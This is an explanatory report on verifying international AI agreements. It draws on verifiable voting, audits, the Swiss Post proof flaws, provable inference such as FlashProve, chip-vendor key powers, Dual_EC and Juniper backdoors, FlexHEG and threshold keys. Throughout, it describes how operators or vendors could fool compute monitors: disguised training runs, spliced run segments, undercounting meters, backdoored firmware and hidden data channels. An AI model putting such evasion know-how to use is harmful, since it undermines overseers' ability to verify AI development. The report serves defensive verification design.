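Each ballot comes with a proof that it contains a 0 or a 1, since otherwise a machine could post an encrypted 500. The key holders add a proof that they decrypted the total correctly. Both are zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Anyone can check the proofs and repeat the multiplication, and a party that distrusts the official checking program can write its own. The key holders must still keep their keys safe. In 2025, an association of cryptographers had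 to repeat a Helios election because a key holder had lost a key.

A system may provide these checks for only part of an election. *vVote* (2014) describes an electronic system that ran alongside ordinary paper voting. Voters could check their electronic votes, and the system proved that its list of votes was correct. But the paper votes had no such proof, so nobody could verify the full announced result.

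### How many challenges are enough

Challenges catch a machine that alters ballots only by chance. Suppose voters challenge 1 per cent of ballots at random and the machines alter 100 ballots. Each altered ballot goes unchallenged with probability 0.99, so all 100 go unchallenged with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If voters challenge 5 per cent, the probability falls to 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent.

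The chance of detecting fraud depends on the number of altered ballots, not on the size of the electorate. If the machines altered 1,000 ballots, a challenge rate of 1 per cent would miss all of them in only about one in 23,000 elections. A small fraud may therefore go undetected, but one large enough to change most election results would almost certainly be caught.

The calculation assumes that the machine cannot predict who will challenge. If it could recognise likely challengers, it could encrypt their votes honestly and alter the rest. The machine therefore has to commit to the code before it asks the voter to choose whether to challenge.

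### Auditing paper ballots

Appel and Stark (2020) argue that computers can count votes safely if officials can use a trustworthy paper trail to check and correct the outcome. In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won. If they don't find that evidence, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the maximum chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result.

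Suppose the machines report that Alice beat Bob by 55 per cent to 45, and the risk limit is 5 per cent. In one common method, the auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.1 (0.55 ÷ 0.5) for each ballot they check that is for Alice, and by 0.9 (0.45 ÷ 0.5) for each one that is for Bob. They stop when the score reaches 20 (1 ÷ 0.05). If Alice had really received half the votes or fewer, the score would not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20.

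If the reported result is correct, this audit takes about 600 ballots on average, whether 100,000 people voted or 10 million. A 60–40 result takes about 150 ballots, while 51–49 takes about 15,000.

A risk-limiting audit shows only that the paper ballots support the announced winner. *SOBA* (2011), which proposes a way to let the public observe such audits, assumes that the election has already passed a compliance audit, a separate check that the paper trail is reliable. If someone swapped the ballot boxes, or if machines printed the wrong name and voters did not notice, the risk-limiting audit could confirm a false result.

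### Proofs that passed although the votes had changed

Cryptographic evidence can also fail. In early 2019, Swiss Post published the source code of its internet voting system, which came from the Spanish company Scytl and was supposed to offer "complete verifiability". Within weeks, outside researchers found that the system could produce proofs that passed verification even when the results were false.

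In this system, several servers took turns shuffling and re-encrypting the encrypted votes so that nobody could connect a decrypted vote to a voter. Each server had to prove that it had shuffled the votes without replacing any. The proof used commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A server commits to a value, receives a random challenge and then opens the commitment. In *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, Lewis, Pereira and Teague showed that anyone who knew certain secret values from the set-up could open a commitment to a different value. An election authority with those values could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed.

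A second flaw affected the proof of correct decryption. In a live proof, a checker sends the prover an unpredictable challenge. For a proof that anyone can check later, the prover usually calculates the challenge by hashing everything it has committed to, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The hash must cover the whole statement being proved, or the prover can adjust the missing part once it knows the challenge. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Lewis, Pereira and Teague, describes a weakness of this kind. A dishonest decryption service could have turned valid votes into nonsense that would not be counted, and still produced a proof of correct decryption that passed the check.

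Both attacks required control of part of the election system but no special equipment. A later paper with the same main title, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues (2020), reports failures in the voters' own checks as well as the public ones, and attributes them to mistakes in implementing the cryptography. Swiss Post withdrew the system before the votes of May 2019, and cantons resumed trials with a redesigned version in 2023. The flaws also mattered outside Switzerland because the Australian state of New South Wales used software from the same vendor, as iTnews' *Crypto defect found in Swiss e-voting system* reported.

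The redesign took years of outside review. In *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System*, Haines, Pereira and Teague (2022) found continuing improvement but significant gaps in the specification. Clearer documents had exposed existing problems, and the reviewers were still raising more questions than they settled.

The Swiss case is a strong argument for a joint body to publish both the code and the specification. It also shows a limit to having every member write its own checking program. If the specification leaves out a necessary test, every program that follows it will accept the same false proof.

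### Voters who do not check and voters who cannot prove it

Few voters use the checks available to them. In Estonia, people who vote online can use a phone to see the vote the server received. According to official figures, 3 to 5 per cent of online voters did this in the elections from 2013 to 2015.

People also miss errors on printed ballots. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard et al., 2020), 241 people voted in a mock polling place where the machines changed one choice on every printout. Without prompting, 40 per cent looked at the printout and only 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong.

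Low rates of checking can still expose a large fraud. If a random 4 per cent of voters checked their votes, the chance that 100 altered votes would all go unnoticed would be only 1.7 per cent (0.96^100). But a voter who finds an error also has to persuade someone else that it is real. At the complaint rate in the American experiment, 100 altered ballots would lead to about seven complaints, which officials in a large election might reasonably attribute to voters pressing the wrong button.

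*Towards end-to-end verifiable online voting* (2019) explains that only the voter can check that the system holds her vote, because nobody else knows what it was. Suppose Maria presses "yes" and challenges the ballot, and the machine reveals a "no". She cannot prove what she pressed, so officials cannot tell whether the machine cheated, she made a mistake or she is lying. If they repeated the election after every complaint, a losing party could cancel any result.

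Maria would have a much stronger case if her ballot disappeared after she cast it. If the machine had signed her code and the code was missing from the bulletin board, anyone could check both facts. Election observers can also make challenges in front of witnesses who see which button they press, as long as the machine cannot tell them apart from ordinary voters.

### From ballots to chips

Monitoring of an AI agreement would be software-independent if an unnoticed fault in the chips, firmware or reporting software could not cause an undetectable error in the joint body's judgement. Monitoring that depended entirely on attestation would fail this test, because if someone stole a key, the joint body would have no second record to check a false report against.

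| Check | In an election | At A's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cast as intended | The voter challenges an encrypted ballot | Only A knows what work the chips really did |
| Recorded as cast | The voter looks up her code | A compares its own copy of a report with the joint body's log |
| Tallied as recorded | Anyone repeats the count | Any member with access to the reports recalculates the totals |
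| Only eligible votes counted | Observers compare the ballots with the list of voters | Inspectors compare the reports with a register of chips |

The last two steps of end-to-end verification transfer fairly well. A would have a receipt for each report, and B could use its own software to recalculate A's total chip use, without trusting a program from A or the joint body.

The method for adding encrypted votes could also make the monitor less useful for spying. If the chips encrypted their daily counts with a key that the members held jointly, the members could decrypt a monthly total without seeing the count for any one day. Researchers have proposed similar methods for household electricity meters. But analysts could no longer look for suspicious days, and a false count would be as easy to add as a true one.

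The most important element missing from an AI agreement is the voter. Maria knows the true input, is independent of the machine and wants it to record her vote correctly. In A's data centre, the party that knows the true input is also the one under suspicion. If a meter undercounts in A's favour, nobody there has a reason to complain, except perhaps a conscientious employee. *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021) states that software independence protects an election only when it has a dedicated and trustworthy observer, and an AI agreement would have to supply one.

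Inspectors could take the voter's place for short periods by running work of known size and checking that the meter counts it correctly. Kimpson's advice to run known training occasionally and see whether a power monitor reacts is a challenge of this kind. As with a voting machine, the test is useful only if the equipment cannot distinguish it from ordinary work.

An election also has a list of eligible voters, which observers can compare with the number of ballots, and any extra ballots are visible on the bulletin board. A joint body has to detect missing entries rather than extra ones, because hidden chips leave no entries to count.

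This gap came up in a discussion of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft proposal for monitoring that doesn't require processors both sides trust. A commenter objected that the two sides would at least need a trusted way to track chips, since a government and its companies could build data centres the inspectors didn't know about. The response was that this was a very important problem but outside the scope of the proposal, because its solutions were more political than technical.

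### Running the work again

One way to check A's account of its work is to repeat some of the work. A would first commit to a record of its programs, data and results. An auditor would then choose parts of the work at random, and a secure facility would run them again to check whether they produce the recorded results.

The hashing taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose for a data centre's outside cables follow the same sequence. The operator has to commit before it knows what the auditor will ask for, just as the voting machine has to print its code before Maria chooses.

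A challenged ballot becomes public and does not count, but A would want to keep challenged work secret and go on using the results. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how a hashing device could avoid leaking that work. The device may send only hashes and a few other permitted messages out of the building. Every message passes through the operator, which calculates the hash itself and compares the two hashes before letting the message leave. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* separates collecting evidence from evaluating it, and the evaluation takes place on computers with no outside connection.

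The amount of work to repeat could be small. A forbidden run lasting a year would use about 32 per cent of the GPU-hours at A's site. If A disguised that run as permitted work and the joint body picked eight samples at random, each covering one hour on one eight-GPU server, the chance of including some of the disguised work would be about 95 per cent (1 − 0.68^8). Repeating all eight samples would take 64 GPU-hours, out of nearly 88 million that year.

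That estimate assumes that re-running disguised work always exposes it. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator might present segments of different training runs as consecutive parts of one run, so the auditor would also have to check that the segments belong together. A successful re-run shows that the declared program gives the declared result, but not which chips originally produced it or what other chips were doing at the time.

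Computers may also get different results from the same calculation even if nobody has tampered with them. *DiFR* (2025) explains that AI chips round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order can change with the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once.

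Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hawkeye* that even a correct calculation may not match an auditor's repeat bit for bit. A joint body could accept small differences, but A might then hide something within the tolerance. For AI work that does not repeat exactly, *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) argues that the choice of tolerance limits the check more than the number of samples does.

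Other researchers try to remove the differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting the exact outputs of language models across four types of Nvidia accelerator, including the A100 and H100. The operator has to report the conditions that affect rounding along with the results, and the auditor's check is then pass or fail. According to *DiFR*, statistical checks are still likely to be necessary where companies use different chips and software. An agreement could reduce that variety by prescribing the settings for declared work.

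Repeating a computation exactly would also make it harder to smuggle information out in variations that look random. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes recomputation that would leave less than 0.01 per cent of the outgoing data usable as a hidden channel, and guesses that such measures might take around a year to put in place.

These methods mostly concern running a finished model. In training, thousands of accelerators combine their results at every step, so rounding differences can arise in many more places.

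The work also has to be repeated somewhere that A trusts with its secrets and B trusts to report the result. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order", but *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says rules for data centres could be verified within a few years, given serious effort, a jointly verified facility and special-purpose hardware in the data centres. Exact results would reduce the trust needed in the facility's chips, because A and B could each supply some of them and compare the answers.

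### FlashProve and the cost of proof

A cryptographic proof would let one party check another's work without repeating it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

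The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that define it. For each proof, the provider writes out the steps of the calculation and encodes them so that a single false step would affect a large share of the encoded data. A hash then selects places for the checker to examine. The checker doesn't need the weights or a GPU, and the proof does not reveal the weights.

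Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that producing proofs takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

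A competing system, Sable, appeared in the same month. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, tested it on three smaller models.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Cost compared with running the model | About 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core or thread | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
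| Checks random choices in the reply | No | Yes |

The overheads are not directly comparable. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, on eight H100s, while Solberg compared Sable with software that runs an integer version of the model.

Both systems prove work done by an integer version of the model, because the rounding in ordinary AI arithmetic is hard to express in a proof. This version sometimes behaves differently from the original. Solberg reports that Sable's version of one model chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions on two sets of text. A provider would have to serve the integer version or accept that some honest replies would not match their proofs.

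Proofs also differ in how much of a reply they cover. According to Solberg, FlashProve normally checks one token per proof, although an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Sable checks the whole reply, including where it stops. But its proofs gradually reveal information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model.

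The Swiss failures are a reason to examine the checking software closely. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol's main security properties. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that they also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast everyday verifier on every test proof. The developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match exactly, so someone still has to compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. A mistake there might reveal the weights, but it could not make a correct verifier accept a false proof.

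*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the integer version by checking random samples of the original calculation and allowing for rounding. The number of samples depends on how much incorrect computation users will tolerate. The system checks 315 samples to reject replies in which half of the computation is wrong, and 2,073 to reject those in which a tenth is wrong.

These numbers are high because a hash determines the samples, so a dishonest provider could keep changing its commitments until the hash selected samples that missed the fault. Song allows for 2^64 attempts and still requires the chance of error to be below one in a trillion. An inspector who chose the samples in person, once, would need only 29 for a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affected a tenth of the work. Live checks by a joint body that can send A its own random challenges would therefore need far fewer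 samples than standalone proofs.

Song's system proves that the provider has a valid record of the calculation, but not which GPU carried it out. Similarly, FlashProve could show that a reply came from an approved model even while other chips in the same building trained a forbidden one.

It would also be impractical for A to prove every reply. If proofs took 70 to 95 times the computing of the original work, A's 10,000 accelerators could do only as much proven work as about 100 to 140 could do without proofs. Proving one reply in 1,000, chosen after A had committed to all of them, would add about 7 to 10 per cent to the computing required. At that rate, 100 false replies would probably all go unchecked (the chance is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent), but if there were 10,000, at least one would almost certainly be caught.

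Verifying limits on training requires a different kind of proof, which Ansari rated as still needing research and development. If this proof had the same relative computing overhead as FlashProve, A's chips would need 22 to 30 years to prove every step of a 116-day run. Proving one step in 10,000 would add less than 1 per cent to the run's computing time, but nobody has built a system that can do this for a large model.

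## Limiting the power of chip makers and key holders

Until someone builds a practical proof of training, the joint body has to rely on reports signed by A's chips. One company controls the keys that make those reports believable, and such keys give their holder up to four powers.

| Power | Who holds it for an H100 today | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Vouching for chips | Nvidia signs each chip's certificate | A false chip with a valid certificate signs invented readings |
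| Approving updates | Nvidia signs all firmware | A new version undercounts, spies on A or disables its chips |
| Revoking devices | Nvidia runs the service that lists withdrawn certificates | Accurate reports from A's chips fail verification |
| Switching chips off | Nobody, according to Nvidia, which denies that its chips have a kill switch | A rival threatens to stop A's data centre |

Anyone who can approve firmware could add an off-switch later, so the last row is less reassuring than it looks. Intel and AMD hold the first three powers over the server processors that sit beside the accelerators. All three companies are American, so one government has legal authority over all of them.

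A company can resist its government. In February 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to help the FBI open a dead gunman's iPhone by writing and signing software that removed the limit on passcode guesses. Apple publicly refused, and the FBI dropped the case the next month after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court decided whether the government could compel such a signature. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and American officials cite it when they warn against Chinese suppliers. PKfail showed that companies can lose keys through carelessness, but a state may also get keys or signatures by court order, theft or purchase.

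### Crypto AG and Juniper

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported that the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970 for $5.75 million. They had the machines designed with hidden weaknesses, so American and German codebreakers could read messages that the customers thought were secret. In the 1980s roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that US codebreakers read came from these machines.

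Most of the company's staff did not know who owned it. In 1977 the company fired an engineer who had fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines, after the Americans complained that they could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages. In 1992 Iran arrested a company salesman who knew nothing of the scheme and held him for nine months. The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA kept its share until the company was broken up in 2018.

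Switzerland's neutrality was part of the machines' appeal, so choosing a vendor from a neutral country would not be enough to solve the joint body's problem. The Soviet Union and China protected their messages by distrusting the company and never buying its machines. A member of an AI agreement would not have that option if the agreement prescribed the equipment.

The Juniper case shows how a weakness that suits one government can end up serving another. Keys have to be unpredictable, so computers make them with random number generators. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST approved one called Dual_EC, which relies on two published constants, P and Q. These are points on a curve, and a secret number d links them:

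P = d × Q.

Nobody can feasibly work out d from P and Q, but whoever chose P and Q could have picked d first and calculated one point from the other. Anyone who knows d needs only a little of the generator's output to predict the rest, including new keys. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. In 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST withdrew Dual_EC the following year.

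Juniper Networks, an American company, began using Dual_EC in its firewalls in 2008. It chose its own Q and passed the output through a second generator, which should have hidden the numbers an attacker would need, but because of a programming error, the firewalls skipped that step. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with another. Anyone who knew the matching d and could intercept the traffic could then decrypt private connections that passed through the firewalls.

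Juniper announced the discovery in December 2015, more than three years later. It issued corrected software at once and then replaced Dual_EC. The company later told members of the US Congress that a foreign government was responsible, and Bloomberg reported in 2021 that investigators had linked the intruders to China.

The intruders had to change little more than one number, and a reviewer cannot tell whether a constant is safe by looking at it. Independent rebuilds would not have revealed the change, because the altered constant was in the source code. If B persuaded a vendor to leave a backdoor in A's chips, a third state might be able to take it over just as quietly.

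### The dispute over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, an accelerator with less computing power than its best chips, to sell in China under US export controls. The US government blocked those sales in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and supply documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

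Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. He said it differed from the software that finds or wipes a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls that software.

The regulator published no technical evidence with its accusation, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a backdoor in the H20. China also had a commercial reason to raise doubts, since it wanted companies to buy Chinese accelerators. But Nvidia could not settle the matter with a denial, because Chinese buyers cannot inspect the whole design, and an honest statement about today's firmware does not bind whoever signs the next version. After Crypto AG and Dual_EC, it was reasonable for a government to ask for more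 than a company's word.

The American case for tracking chips is based on a real smuggling problem. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in response to senators' questions in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Supporters of the Chip Security Act quoted by the House Foreign Affairs Committee argue that location checks would make it harder for China to get American computing power illegally. The committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*.

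An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism for location verification before export. The current version of the bill leaves more choice. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of facilities, assurances from companies and signals from the chips as options.

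As of 4 December 2026, the bill was not yet law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), a Brookings Institution analyst says President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending.

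Chip companies have taken inconsistent positions on the tracking requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America also reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A company can reasonably believe a feature is feasible and still object to being forced to build it.

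Nvidia has since taken a partial step in this direction on its own. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips for US export audits. The tool covers over 100,000 GPUs so far. Nvidia also announced a new team, led by a new vice president, that will work with the US intelligence and national security community. A Chinese official who already suspected Nvidia would be unlikely to find the announcement reassuring, although none of this is evidence of a backdoor, and a company under pressure over smuggling has good reason to talk to its government.

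Other countries' spies can also target vendors. In November 2026, allegations that Chinese intelligence had targeted Nvidia's Jensen Huang revived the chip bills in Congress. China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless and said Washington was using them to justify a technological "blockade", according to The Straits Times' *US using spy claims related to Nvidia’s Jensen Huang to justify technology* (2026). Whether or not the allegations are true, a joint body that depended on one company's keys would also depend on that company to resist every other state's intelligence service.

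A treaty could not adopt Fleet Intelligence or the bill's location checks as they are. They give the US government evidence about other countries' chips, and A would want at least the same evidence about chips in the United States.

### Designs that anyone can read

Publishing the design of the part that holds the keys is one way to rely less on the vendor. In 2019, Google and several partners began OpenTitan, an open design for a complete security chip. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open design for a smaller block that a company can build into its own processor to measure firmware and sign reports.

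Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a patient, open process could produce much more secure chips than commercial development does. Chip companies rush to release new products, and their customers can't easily judge how secure those products are. Open projects have modest budgets, but Aarne and Petrie say governments and philanthropists could easily increase them.

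Experts can still miss a subtle weakness in a published design, as Dual_EC showed. Aarne and Petrie therefore want designers from rival states to justify every choice to one another. DES, a US encryption standard from the 1970s, contained some unexplained tables that the NSA had influenced, and outsiders suspected a backdoor for years. In 1994 one of the designers at IBM explained that the tables protected DES against a method of attack that the public had not known about when it was designed. Explaining this at the start would have avoided most of the suspicion, but it would also have revealed the attack.

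Opening the design also doesn't change who holds the keys. A company that builds an OpenTitan chip can keep a copy of the secret it installs, and the company that signs the firmware can still sign a bad version. Caliptra allows a second signature on its firmware, from the machine's owner, and a treaty could give control of that signature to the joint body. The meters and the rest of the accelerator would remain closed, however, so a Caliptra block that is working correctly might still sign a false count.

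Britain's experience with Huawei shows how hard it is to judge a foreign vendor's products, even with unusual access. From 2010, a centre in Oxfordshire that Huawei paid for and British officials oversaw examined the Chinese company's network equipment and source code. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering, which British officials did not attribute to interference by the Chinese state. The centre also struggled to confirm that the code it had examined was the code running in British networks. Nor could inspection make Britain independent of decisions in Beijing or Washington. In July 2020, after US sanctions disrupted Huawei's supply of chips, the British government ordered operators to remove the company's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

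### Comparing chips with the agreed design

Even if every member accepts a design, the factory could build something else. Inspectors can take a sample of finished chips, strip them layer by layer, photograph the circuits and compare them with the design files.

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested such a comparison in 2023. They made 40 small changes to the design files of four chips, so that the real chips no longer matched, and looked for the mismatches in electron microscope images. They found 37. The three they missed were all on the most modern chip, which used 28-nanometre technology. Today's accelerators have much finer circuits, so a small security chip made with older technology would be easier to check than the accelerator it monitors. Its maker would also reveal fewer trade secrets by sharing the complete layout, which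 the comparison requires.

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000 and using the most expensive imaging on only some of those. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). The chance would be 96 per cent for the 3,200 accelerators that A needs for a year-long forbidden run, but only 1 per cent for ten devices, which might be enough to steal a valuable model or to frame A with false readings. These figures assume that inspectors image every sampled device fully and recognise every alteration.

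Small batches of flawed chips need other defences. Aarne and Petrie propose sending chips at random to different testing facilities not run by the manufacturer, and giving each customer a random mixture of devices. B could then plant a flaw in ten chips but could not easily direct them to A. Representatives of each major bloc would watch the factories, and manufacturing machines might need the joint body's authorisation to produce a different design.

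These measures work best for chips that the members have not yet ordered. The joint body would find it much harder to learn who has handled the millions of accelerators already installed.

### A guard processor under shared control

Under the most ambitious published proposal, FlexHEG, much of the vendor's power would be shared among multiple parties. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a tamper-proof enclosure containing the accelerator, its memory and a separate secure processor. Everything going into or out of the accelerator would pass through the secure processor, which could measure a training run, sign a statement about it or block it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the accelerator.

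The secure processor would accept new firmware only with signatures from an agreed number of parties, so neither the vendor nor its government could change the rules alone. Its design would be open source, and owners could compile the updates themselves. It would send no report without the owner's permission, and Petrie and colleagues expect it to work even with no outside connection. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) presents this local checking as a way to address the objections of states that would never accept chips that "call home" to a regulator or rival.

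States that could not agree on one secure processor might use two. Aarne and Petrie describe a device in which each bloc supplies a processor built to the same specification, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without a matching one in the other. The cost of security might rise from 5 to 10 per cent of the accelerator's cost. Both blocs would also have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's might achieve this. Each bloc could also stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer, which would lock the device.

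Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of FlexHEG was feasible but unsure how secure it could be, and they expected development to take several years. Their planned prototype would cost less than $5,000 a unit and was not meant to meet all the security requirements. The enclosure is the hardest part to trust, because engineers cannot check a physical barrier mathematically the way they can check software. Aarne and Petrie accept that inspectors would at first have to examine randomly chosen devices for signs of tampering.

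The rule about updates creates a different problem. To keep every chip current, the secure processor might block an accelerator that had gone without an update for, say, three months. If the parties fell out and stopped signing updates, A's data centre would eventually stop working. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest letting chips return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many can work together. A's 10,000 accelerators would keep running in small groups, but A could not train a large model, even one the agreement allowed.

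### Splitting a key among several holders

Shared approval can work in two ways. The chip can require several separate signatures, which show who approved what. Alternatively, the parties can split one key among themselves with a threshold scheme, so that any k of the n holders can use it together but fewer cannot.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the classic method in 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Someone draws a line that starts at height 7 and rises by a random amount, here 4, at each step:

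y = 7 + 4x.

The holders get the points at x = 1, 2 and 3, which have heights 11, 15 and 19. Two holders with the first and third points can work out that the line rises by 8 in two steps, or 4 a step, so it starts at 11 − 4 = 7. A single holder learns nothing about the starting height, because a line from any starting height could pass through that holder's point. To require three holders, the scheme uses a curve with one more random number, which it takes three points to determine. Real schemes use enormous numbers and keep only the remainders after a division, as with the encrypted votes.

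This simple version exposes the key to whoever draws the line and to the computer that puts the key back together. Newer methods let the holders create their shares jointly and each produce part of a signature, so the whole key never exists in one place. The holders can also replace all the shares from time to time without changing the key, which makes old stolen shares useless.

A higher k makes the key harder to misuse but easier to lose. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an election for directors and officers on the voting system Helios. It gave three trustees a part of the decryption key each and required all three parts, so that no two trustees could conspire to read people's votes. When voting ended in November, nobody could decrypt the result because one trustee had irretrievably lost his part, which the IACR put down to an honest mistake.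 Nobody had attacked the system, and the encryption had worked as designed. The IACR held the election again and required only two of the three parts.

Suppose a key is split among three holders, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of losing their share. If using the key requires all three shares, the probability that it becomes unusable is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent, because losing any one share is enough. If it requires any two, the key becomes unusable only if at least two holders lose their shares, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7 per cent.

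The same arithmetic applies if each holder has an independent 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. Misusing the 3-of-3 key requires all three holders to be corrupt, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent. Misusing the 2-of-3 key requires only two corrupt holders, so the risk is 0.7 per cent.

| Shares needed | Chance that the key becomes unusable | Chance that someone can misuse it |
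|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.4% | 0.0006% |

On these assumptions, the IACR's rule change made an accidental loss about 20 times less likely and a conspiracy 58 times more likely. That was sensible for an association's election. The joint body could reduce both risks by having more key holders.

The internet already depends on an arrangement like this. A master key protects the top level of the system that turns website names into network addresses, and since 2010 volunteers from many countries have helped to guard it. The key is kept at two sites, each with seven volunteers, and at least three of the seven must take part before anyone can use it there. Restoring the key from a backup would require five of another seven volunteers. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed a signing ceremony until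 a locksmith drilled it open. That spring the pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling, so the organisers signed several months of material in advance. A joint body would face similar problems, so these precedents are useful. But both sites are in the United States and are run by an American non-profit, which rival states might not accept for keys that control AI chips.

### Counting governments and separating powers

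The table is too optimistic for a treaty, because officials from the same government do not act independently. If B and its allies held five of seven shares, they could use a 5-of-7 key whenever they liked. The agreement should therefore require a minimum number of holders from each bloc as well as a minimum total. Suppose A's bloc and B's bloc each appoint three holders, and any action needs two from each. Even if B's whole bloc conspired, it would have to corrupt two of A's three holders, and the probability of that is 0.7 per cent on the earlier assumption. The probability that lost shares would make the key unusable is 1.4 per cent.

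Either bloc could then refuse to sign anything. The effect of a refusal depends on what the key authorizes, so each power a key can grant should have its own key and rule. The division below is inferred from the failures above, because no treaty has tried one.

The joint body could rely less on Nvidia to vouch for chips by keeping its own register of public keys, recording each chip's key when inspectors from both sides receive the chip. It would then rely on Nvidia's certificates only at delivery, and Nvidia could not add a false chip to the register by signing a certificate later. The register would not help if Nvidia had kept copies of the chips' secret keys. Chips could generate new keys after delivery, but the members would have to trust the random number generator, which could have a backdoor like the one suspected in Dual_EC.

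Revocation should happen in two steps. If any member reported a stolen key, the joint body could immediately mark that chip's reports as doubtful and send inspectors. A final decision to reject the reports would need approval from both blocs, after the member using the chip had a chance to respond. If member B ordered Nvidia to revoke member A's certificates, B could then trigger an inspection but not a finding that A had cheated.

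Updates are harder, because requiring joint approval would let A delay repairs, while an emergency exception could let in unchecked code. An agreement might allow an emergency version to run for a few weeks, with its source code open to all members, and treat readings from that period as weaker evidence until both blocs had approved the code.

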